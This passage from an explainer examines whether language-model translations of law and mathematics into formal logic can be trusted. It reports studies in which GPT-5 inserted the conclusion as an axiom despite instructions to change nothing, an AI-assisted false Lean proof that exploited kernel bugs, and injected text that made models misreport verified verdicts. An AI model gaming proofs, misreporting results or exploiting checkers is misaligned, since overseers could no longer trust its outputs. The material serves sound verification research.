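There is less evidence on unedited statutes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. The code was grammatically valid 88.8% of the time, but this is a much weaker requirement than being correct. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system for translating requirements about time that did well on standard tests. On driving law, its main limitation was that the formal vocabulary lacked words for what the law describes.

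### Vague terms and hidden choices

The main objection to encoding law is that much of it deliberately leaves room for judgement. Legislatures use terms such as "reasonable" or "good cause" because they cannot foresee every case. Sunny describes an Indiana welfare system whose software treated missing paperwork as "failure to cooperate" and ended benefits on a large scale, whereas a caseworker might have asked whether the applicant was in hospital.

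Defenders of encoding can reply that a program could leave an ambiguous term blank for a person to fill in. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a language called s(LAW) that returns several answers to a case, depending on how somebody resolves such terms.

Suppose Charlie's rule counts a child who is away from home as living with his parent if the absence is "reasonable", and Charlie has left to work abroad for a year. A program can run the rules twice, once assuming that the absence is reasonable and once assuming that it isn't. If Charlie is married, he doesn't qualify either way, so nobody needs to decide whether his absence is reasonable. If he is unmarried, the two results differ, and the program refers that question to an official. Murphy, Babikian and Chechik propose the same division of labour for judging whether a sentence is accusatory.

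The official has to be the one who decides whether an absence was "reasonable", though. In Amazon's service, a true-or-false variable could represent "reasonable", but language models set its value from the conversation. If an applicant simply writes that his absence was reasonable, the models may record this as a premise, and the solver will treat it as true.

The second part of the objection is harder to answer. Encoding a rule means interpreting it, even when its words look precise. If Charlie goes to university and comes home only for the holidays, for example, it is unclear whether Charlie still "lives with a parent". Merigoux's team had to decide what "2 years" means in section 121 and whether the years of owning a home and living in it must overlap. A regulation answers the first question by equating a year with 365 days. Where no such guidance exists, the programmer's choice becomes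 the rule for every applicant. A program can flag only the ambiguities that somebody has noticed and listed, such as the word "reasonable".

Choosing simpler texts doesn't avoid this. The tax forms that Han's team translated are easy to encode partly because the officials who wrote them had already interpreted the statute. A program that reproduces the forms perfectly also reproduces any mistake in that interpretation, and the forms have less legal authority than the statute.

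Formal code makes such choices easier to find and dispute, since a lawyer can point to the line that sets a year at 365 days. Whether the choice is right is a legal question, which past decisions may help to answer. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* compares encoded rules with independent records of real outcomes, and uses those records to test a reading of a contested provision that determines which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized. Most earlier evaluations compared encoded rules with the administration's own software or a calculator, which can't reveal a misreading that both programs share.

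## How can one tell whether the formal version says what the words said?

Past decisions can show that a rule was misread, but only after an office has made enough of them. A model's argument about a new applicant needs its own translation, and there is no record to test that translation against. The solver or proof assistant can't check either translation, because it receives only the formulas.

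### Three wrong versions that pass

Charlie's rule, as a formula, is:

∀x: (Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x)) → Qualifies(x)

A translator can get this wrong in ways that cause no error message.

| Mistake | Formal version | What the checker then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped implication | ∀x: Qualifies(x) → (Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x)) | A proof that an applicant who lives alone doesn't qualify |
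| Dropped condition | ∀x: Under21(x) → Qualifies(x) | A proof that a 19-year-old with her own flat qualifies |
| Conclusion entered as a premise | Qualifies(charlie) | A proof that Charlie qualifies, whatever his file contains |

The swapped version turns "if" into "only if", so it supports a valid proof for refusing the applicant who lives alone, although the real rule leaves that case open. The dropped condition is harder to notice because the version without it still correctly approves Charlie.

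In Lean, where the word "axiom" introduces a premise, the third mistake looks like this:

```
axiom h : Qualifies charlie
theorem goal : Qualifies charlie := h
```

Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and it is right to, since every statement follows from itself.

### Do models change the premises to get a proof?

A model that has to deliver a proof could get one by mistranslating the original words. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls this "formalization gaming" and defines it as an error that makes a proof possible where a faithful translation would not, so the term doesn't imply that the model made the error on purpose.

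The researchers gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises and a conclusion in English, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In some runs it chose which answer to prove, and in others the researchers told it. They sometimes added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. They ran every condition three times and let the model revise code that Lean rejected.

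Between 87% and 99% of the one-pass outputs compiled in Lean. When the models chose what to prove and gave a definite answer, that answer was right 94% to 98% of the time. When told what to prove, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, even with the hint. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming.

They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examine 124 proofs that led to wrong answers, and it judged 95 of the translations faithful. A valid proof from faithful premises should not reach a wrong answer unless the puzzle is faulty or ambiguous, so either many of the puzzles had problems or the judge missed errors. There is evidence of both. Seven of the FOLIO problems had premises that contradicted each other, and another had the wrong official answer. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. In one case the judge missed,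 the conclusion concerned a design *by* Max, but DeepSeek-R1 formalised it as a design that Max adores.

The two-stage version separated the jobs. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem without a proof. It then received this file again, with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms anyway. Kim's team analysed 105 of these cases:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
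|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented statement | 13 |
| A statement that contradicted the others | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof, and they made the answers worse. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 gave a definite answer in 90 two-stage runs, but in 13 of the one-pass runs in which it could choose freely.

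A program can easily detect this kind of error by comparing the two files. Kim's team asked the model to return the complete file, but a system could easily prevent the error by keeping its own copy of the axioms and accepting only the proof from the model.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the file. Its errors were in the first stage, where a comparison between stages can't detect them. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further premise connecting the city to the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought included the observation that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", was correct, and the judge did not flag the mistranslation.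 GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't find a proof, added the conclusion as an axiom, and then wrongly answered "uncertain".

Scoring models on correct answers would therefore rank the one with the worse translation higher. Because nothing flags cases like DeepSeek-R1's, the experiment can't show how common they are. It does show that separating the two jobs, as VeryTrace does in its own way, can move errors elsewhere without removing them.

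### Translating the formula back

One way to test a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,100 puzzles, using GPT-4o-mini to translate in both directions. It scored the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 100 and checked each formula against a reference.

| Similarity score | Puzzles | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
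|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% |

A high score suggested that a formula was correct, but a low score was weak evidence of an error, since more than half of the lowest-scoring formulas were correct. An office that rejected every formula scoring below 70 would discard about 300 correct ones to avoid about 250 wrong ones.

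The scoring method also has a blind spot. It is based on how often each word occurs, and in its usual form it ignores their order. Consider these two sentences:

- If a child is under 21 and lives with a parent, the child qualifies.
- If a child qualifies, the child is under 21 and lives with a parent.

An implication and its swapped version contain exactly the same words, so the swapped version could score 100. Liu and colleagues state that their round trip tests whether a translation is stable, not whether it preserves the original meaning.

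A language model could compare the texts instead, but the model that translates the formula back into words may also correct its errors. If the formula omits the condition about living with a parent, a model that has seen many benefit rules might put it back. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object more generally, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that somebody then has to establish that the back-translation is faithful, which is the original problem in reverse.

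Some systems translate the formula into English, translate that English into a second formula, and have a solver compare the two formulas. The comparison doesn't use the original sentence, so a wrong formula can pass if it is clearly written. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tried this check on ProofWriter, and it accepted 90% of the correct formulas and 78% of the formulas they had deliberately altered.

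### Asking for several translations

Independent translations that agree are more likely to be right, provided that they don't share a source of error. Amazon's policy checker uses this idea when it requires three translations to match. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, use it to produce training data. For each text, Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes ten translations, and Z3 sorts them into groups of logically equivalent formulas. The spread of the groups is measured by their entropy:

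entropy = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of group i. If all ten translations agree, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms and equal weight for each translation, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 and an even split between two groups gives 0.69. When entropy is low, the method takes a translation from the largest group. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. When it is high, the method tries to merge the two leading translations or drops the example.

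Hou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the selected translations. On FOLIO, the share of problems it translated correctly on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 44.1%. Training it on Claude's translations without this selection raised the share to 39.9%, so most of the gain came from learning from a stronger model.

They also tested directly whether agreement identifies the right translation. All scores were lower in that experiment. A randomly chosen translation from the trained model was right 24.1% of the time, and one from the largest group was right 25.9% of the time. In 68.5% of cases none of the ten translations was right, so voting could not have helped.

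Translations by one model, following one prompt, can easily share a mistake. The prompt that Hou and colleagues print includes a worked example in which Rina is "either dependent on caffeine or a student, but not both". The example translates this as `(not (xor ...))`, but "xor" already means "one or the other but not both", so the formula asserts the opposite of the sentence. If the model imitates the example, ten translations could agree and all be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because it clearly signals that a person should check the translations. In Kim's experiments, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another.

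### Comparing formulas with a solver

If somebody trustworthy has already written a reference formula, a solver can test whether a new one means the same. It looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false:

φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is unsatisfiable,

where ↔ stands for "if and only if". For the mistranslation of Charlie's rule that requires only living with *someone who is a parent*, the solver could return the 19-year-old lodger whose landlady has children. This test is exact, but an office that has a reference formula for every argument hardly needs a translator. The reference may also be only one of several legitimate readings. Clark and Katz cite an audit of translation test sets in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one.

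Their own system, FOL-Proof, does without a reference by working out the readings that a sentence permits:

1. A hand-written grammar of English analyses the sentence and returns every structure it finds.
2. A program lists the possible orders of words such as "every", "a" and "not", each of which may give a different meaning.
3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

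"Every student saw a teacher", for example, has two readings:

∀x: Student(x) → ∃y: (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y))

∃y: Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x: (Student(x) → Saw(x, y))

The first formula allows the students to have seen different teachers, while the second requires that they all saw the same one. FOL-Proof accepts either formula. It rejects the model's formula only if it has completed its search and every reading it can turn into a formula differs from the model's. If it can neither accept nor reject the formula, it abstains.

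Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half the formulas were correct, and each of the others had one deliberate error. The judges in the table are small language models.

| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best single judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
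| Formula to English and back | 0.9% | 98.8% |

A larger model would probably make a better judge, so the gap is weak evidence about the best current models. FOL-Proof's result is impressive, though its designers supplied the sentences. On formulas written by language models, it agreed with the reference in at least 99.7% of cases on all four test sets.

The system achieves this accuracy partly by abstaining, and it reached no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas for ProofWriter. When Clark and Katz allowed a solver to answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise, every answer was right, but the solver answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. Without that requirement, it answered 76.5% of all questions correctly, and about one in seven of its answers was wrong. Coverage was higher on two other sets, at 56.7% and 70.2%.

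The few wrong acceptances come from the method itself. FOL-Proof allowed "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, a reading that a grammar can produce but speakers rarely intend. A benefits rule could have the same problem. Taken word by word, "lives with a parent" can mean living with somebody who has children, so a method that accepts every grammatical reading might accept the lodger's version too. FOL-Proof also can't yet handle Charlie's rule if the rule includes his age as a number, because FOL-Proof's logic has no arithmetic and no functions such as age(x). For each test set, Clark and Katz also needed a separate profile of conventions, which a language model helped them write.

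FOL-Proof can also help a model correct its translations. Of 500 rejected translations, models repaired 4.8% when told only to try again, 22.8% when given a diagnosis, and 62.6% when given the formulas for the closest permitted readings. In the last case, the model may copy a reading that the grammar permits but the writer didn't mean.

### Trying out cases

People who can't read formulas can still say how particular cases ought to turn out. Testers have to choose those cases with possible mistakes in mind. Charlie's case doesn't reveal the dropped condition, but the case of a 19-year-old with her own flat does. A tester can check whether a conclusion was entered as a premise by removing Charlie's birth year from the file and seeing whether the proof still passes.

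Solvers can help find such cases. Clark and Katz describe CLOVER, a system in which a solver finds a situation where two candidate translations give different results, and a language model decides which result fits the text. An official could make that decision instead, by answering a question such as "Should a 19-year-old lodger qualify because his landlady has children?" That is easier than deciding which of two formulas is right, and it concerns the point on which they differ.

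Passing such tests shows only that the formula is right for the cases tried, and Han's tax programs had branches that no test return reached. Comparing two candidates also can't reveal a mistake that both contain. If every translation of Charlie's rule omits the age limit, the translations won't disagree over age, so the solver may never produce the case of a 40-year-old who lives with his mother.

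### Why no translator can always get it right

Bastounis and colleagues prove that some of these difficulties would remain with any future AI. Their theorem concerns texts that depend on an unstated assumption that something exists. For example, "the least number for which this equation has no solution" has a meaning only if there is such a number.

Their example uses a list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. A textbook picks the polynomial with number e and makes two definitions:

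n_e = the least n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k

r_e = 1 / (n_e + 1)

It then states that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. This is school algebra if r_e is a number. But if every n has a solution, n_e doesn't exist, so r_e refers to nothing and a faithful translator should decline to translate the sentence.

To decide when to decline, the translator would have to determine whether n_e exists, and no program can always do that. A result about equations in whole numbers lets us describe any computer program by a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Then n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could tell whether any program stops on any input, which is already impossible, couldn't always determine this.

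Bastounis and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the number of limits a solution needs. Deciding whether a program stops takes one limit. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, guessing "never stops" until it does stop. The guess is eventually right and stays right, but nobody can know when that has happened. Deciding whether n_e exists takes two nested limits. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the textbook's definition can raise the number to any level, so no fixed number of limits would be enough for a translator that handled all such texts. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

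The theorem concerns the worst case for a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", as FOL-Proof does. It also doesn't show that such texts are common. A human mathematician faces the same obstacle. One practical way around it is to write the hidden assumption as a premise, "suppose that such an n exists", and leave someone to defend it. The theorem doesn't cover vague words such as "reasonable", for which there may be no correct answer to compute.

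A small language can avoid the difficulty by restricting the things it can refer to. A fixed vocabulary isn't enough by itself, because a language with only whole numbers, addition, multiplication and "for every" can still express the troublesome definitions. If a benefits language refers only to people listed in the file, a program can search the list to find out whether "the applicant's parent" exists. The theorem then no longer applies, but a translator can still choose the wrong formula.

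Even with such a language, the program has to make that check. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in Lean where the check is missing. Their equation, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, has a solution for every n, so n_e doesn't exist. But a standard Lean function for the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem. A benefits program could fail in the same way. If a rule limits the parent's income and the file lists no parent, a program that treats missing income as 0 would count the condition as met.

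### Can people read the formulas?

If no automatic test is enough, a person can compare the formula with the text. Researchers have often assumed that people can do this well. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, none of which had tested this claim on anyone but its authors.

They ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw a robot version of capture the flag and a formal specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would be expected to do slightly better. People tended to answer "valid", and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Training helped somewhat. Presenting the formula as English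 text made no significant difference, which is discouraging for designers of readable languages.

The task was harder than comparing a formula with a sentence because people had to work out what the formula implied for a whole game. But an official who approves a rule also needs to foresee its consequences. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examined how people trained in formal methods misunderstand temporal logic, and points out that a tool will apply a misunderstood property just as it would any other.

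Checking a formula may be easier with a tool such as *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), which links each part of the formula to the phrase it came from so that a person can correct one part at a time. An official could see at once that no part of the formula corresponds to "lives with a parent". The links help less when each part is right but the parts are grouped wrongly, which was the most common undetected error in NeuroNL2LTL.

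### Is it enough to read the statement?

Mathematicians who use Lean have a good reply to much of this. A proof may be millions of lines long, but nobody has to read it. If the theorem's statement is correct and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however the AI found the proof.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, supports this reply. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", or break down after a finite time, and published the proof both as prose and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found differences. One lemma in the prose bounds the first m derivatives of a result using m + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it needs a stronger assumption and proves less. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes that compiling the code can't reveal this difference.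 Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof.

Lean has checked the theorem, so none of this casts doubt on it, but the Lean proof doesn't show that every step of the prose is correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the prose is wrong. They use a smaller example to show that a Lean proof can be valid even when the prose argument it was meant to formalize is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for it in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

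Whether this matters depends on what the check is for. Someone who only wants to know whether Charlie qualifies can accept any valid proof from the right premises. But if the office sends Charlie a letter explaining its reasons, he needs the proof to match the letter. A system that silently repairs a faulty argument could certify an explanation that nobody has checked.

Reading the statement also means reading every definition it uses. In the example with n_e, the final line is ordinary algebra, and the error is in a definition above it. Only a reader who knows what Lean does with an empty set would notice it. Experts can catch such errors. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious faults. Meta had reported 56% of the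 target statements in one book as formalised, and a reader couldn't find any of these without a fatal error.

A Lean proof in mathematics normally relies on a few axioms that everyone has agreed on in advance. In a benefits case, as in Kim's puzzles, every fact and every rule is an axiom that somebody has just written. A reviewer therefore has to read the whole statement, "these facts and these rules entail this conclusion". A reviewer who read only "Charlie qualifies" would miss all three mistakes in the table.

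The full statement for Charlie's approval is still short, with four premises and a conclusion. If experts have already reviewed and locked the formal rule, the official only has to check the facts against the file. A refusal also needs the premise that there is no other way to qualify, which only somebody who knows the rest of the rule book can judge. For a tax return, the formal statement of what a person owes is the whole tax program, which had more than 10,000 lines in Han's study. Where the rule depends on whether an absence was "reasonable", comparing even a short statement with the rule book won't settle the case.

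## What must still be trusted after the check passes?

Suppose an official has compared the formal statement of Charlie's case with the rule book, and the checker has accepted the proof. The approval still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean. In the order in which the office relies on them, its parts are:

1. The facts entered. If a clerk typed the wrong birth year, or Charlie moved out last month, a premise is false and the proof passes anyway.
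2. The rules. The office must have encoded the version in force, with exceptions such as the one for married children.
3. The translation. The formulas must mean what the model's words meant, which no automatic test can fully establish.
4. The checker. The solver or kernel must work correctly, and so must the compiler that built it and the computer that runs it.
5. The sentence the user reads. Somebody, or some program, has to turn the verdict into a letter.

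For decisions about machines or traffic, the facts also include a model of the physical world, which can have errors of its own.

### How the errors combine

Some invented rates show how quickly small errors add up. Suppose that among decisions that pass the check, the translation is faithful in 95% and the letter reports the verdict correctly in 99%. If the two kinds of error are independent, both steps go right in

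0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405,

or about 94% of cases. If the facts are also correct in 98% of cases and the rules in 99%, the figure falls to about 91%. Replacing a checker that fails once in 10,000 cases with a perfect one would then gain about a hundredth of a percentage point. Improving the translation from 95% to 99% would gain almost four points.

Translation and reporting errors probably aren't independent, because the same language model may write both the formulas and the letter, and a long or ambiguous file makes both jobs harder. In a chain where every step has to go right, this makes only a small difference. Both steps go right in 95% of cases if every reporting error falls on a case that also has a translation error, and in 94% if the errors never coincide. Any other pattern gives a figure within that range.

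A backup checker helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first checker's. Suppose each checker accepts one in every 1,000 bad proofs. If their mistakes are independent, about one bad proof in a million gets past both. If a shared flaw makes them accept the same bad proofs, the second checker adds nothing, and one in 1,000 still gets through.

Errors in the rules can also affect many cases at once. If 2% of files contain a wrong fact, about 20 applicants in 1,000 are at risk. If there is a 1% chance that somebody encoded a rule wrongly, probably nobody is harmed, but an error could harm every applicant to whom the rule applies.

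An office also has to measure these rates on decisions that have passed, because the check can change the share of translations that are faithful. Suppose 950 of 1,000 translations are faithful. If the solver can prove the conclusion from 300 of the faithful ones and all 50 of the others, only 300 of the 350 passes, or 86%, rest on a faithful translation. This could happen if the unfaithful translations include the conclusion as a premise, as some of GPT-5's did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Amazon's policy checker had the opposite effect, and the answers it approved were correct far more often than the answers as a whole.

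### Small kernels and second checkers

Lean is a large program, and most of its code helps people write proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and Z3, says in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that users need to trust only the kernel. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, or even to prove correct.

Lean can export a finished proof as data, so other programs can check it too. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. A false proof has to exploit a weakness in each checker to get past both Lean's own and nanoda.

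In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, questions whether second checkers are worthwhile. He objects that storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types of data, whereas Isabelle uses code outside its kernel to derive such definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code can't make the logic contradictory. Paulson was writing a few days after Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted a false proof.

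### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with help from AI. It contained none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing proofs. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. On 1 August, de Moura published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), which explains what had gone wrong.

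Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. Such a definition can be nested inside another type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The outer type (here, the list) may have parameters. To process a nested definition, the kernel generated an auxiliary type, which omitted any parameter that the outer type's fields didn't mention. The kernel therefore never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. A nonsensical expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that never holds and from which any other statement follows.

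Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the user's code would have caught the bad expression. The exploit relied on metaprogramming, code that constructs other code, to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions without help from the rest of the system.

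Nanoda did check the position that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made its old version wrongly accept the expression there. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that bad proofs arrive at random, so it fails if a person or an AI can search for a proof that exploits two bugs together. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the kernel's.

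On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. They also made several other changes:

- The kernel now checks that the parameters of a nested definition really behave as parameters.
- A public collection of tests for Lean kernels now includes the exploit.
- The public website for checking untrusted Lean proofs now runs nanoda by default, with daily updates.
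- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The developers fixed all those it found.

Nanoda caught all the additional bugs, so somebody who had used both checkers would have been safe from them. This weakens Paulson's objection, although it was the AI that discovered the bugs.

In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. But the official Lean kernel checked that proof, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche misbehave. Breitner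 therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

Even if the kernel is perfect, somebody who looks only at the screen must also trust software outside it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed with blue check marks, its usual sign of success. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text.

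### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead the user. In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out what to ask before relying on such code, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four questions, which amount to:

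1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot the error in a two-line statement, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have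 made the theorem false. A proof gives a benefits office no such evidence about its rules, because a decision can be proved from a wrong rule as easily as from the right one.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

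Using more kernels doesn't help with the first question. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This version replaces exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof.

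Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He advises running such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files.

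For the third question, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Its developers also provide a tool called comparator. Lean's documentation shows that the user gives comparator the intended statement and the permitted axioms. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* describes a software project that allows only Lean's three standard axioms. A benefits office could add the facts and rules of Charlie's case to the permitted list, and comparator would then reject a proof that used the conclusion as an extra axiom.

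Answering the fourth question requires up-to-date independent kernels. Comparator alone isn't enough, because the Collatz bug could get past it, according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026).

None of the tests can replace the others. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents one honest Lean file and six deceptive ones, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven compile. Listing the axioms exposes two of the deceptive files, and rechecking with a kernel exposes another. Only reading the statements and definitions exposes the remaining three.

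Few people who rely on a proof will do any of this themselves. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but he calls his belief basically an appeal to authority in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Charlie is in the same position unless he can find somebody outside the office to repeat the check.

### From the verdict to the letter

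A solver returns a word such as "unsatisfiable", and in many systems a language model turns it into the sentence that the user reads. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, model the whole process in four steps:

1. Formalise: a language model turns the question q into a formula φ.
2. Decide: a solver returns a verdict v, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", together with a certificate.
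3. Certify: a checker confirms that the certificate supports v.
4. Narrate: a language model turns v into an answer a.

A fixed rule, ρ, gives the correct conclusion for each verdict. In Charlie's refutation test, φ consists of the premises and the negation of "Charlie qualifies". So ρ(unsatisfiable) is "the premises prove that Charlie qualifies", and ρ(satisfiable) is "the premises don't prove it".

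The certificate covers the verdict but not the answer in which a model reports it. Huang and Deng found that untrusted text in a model's input can make the model misreport a verified verdict. Without such text, four of the five small models they tested never reversed a conclusion, and the fifth did so in 4 of 240 answers.

An answer can restate the verdict and also give a conclusion, so a monitoring program could check different parts of it. The verdict monitor compares the restated verdict with the real one, the consistency monitor compares the conclusion with the restated verdict, and the conclusion monitor compares the conclusion with ρ(v). The table assumes that the verified verdict on Charlie is "unsatisfiable".

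| Restated verdict | Stated conclusion | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Proved | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unsatisfiable | Not proved | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Satisfiable | Not proved | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Huang and Deng prove that a monitor needs both the stated conclusion and the verified verdict to catch every reversal without false alarms. In the second row, the verdict monitor receives the same information as in the first, so it can't reject the wrong answer without also rejecting the correct one. In the third row, the consistency monitor receives the same information as it would for a correct answer about an applicant whose verdict really was "satisfiable". A reversal is a mismatch between the stated conclusion and the verified verdict, and only the conclusion monitor compares the two.

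A program has to compute ρ(v) to make that comparison, so it can then print the result. Huang and Deng propose this remedy. It also avoids a practical problem with the monitor, which has to extract the conclusion from the model's prose and might extract the wrong one.

The printed sentence must be worded carefully. If the verdict is "satisfiable", the letter may state that the file and the rules don't prove Charlie's entitlement, but not that he has none. Concluding that he has none requires the second half of the refutation test. If the case turns on whether an absence was "reasonable", the verdict doesn't determine the answer, and the program can't print one until an official decides.

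Huang and Deng's guarantee covers only the conclusion. With a domain-specific language, the office could also print the premises, translating each formal premise into a fixed English phrase that an expert has approved in advance. But the certificate doesn't cover any paragraph a language model adds to explain the decision.

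## Did the checked argument produce the decision?

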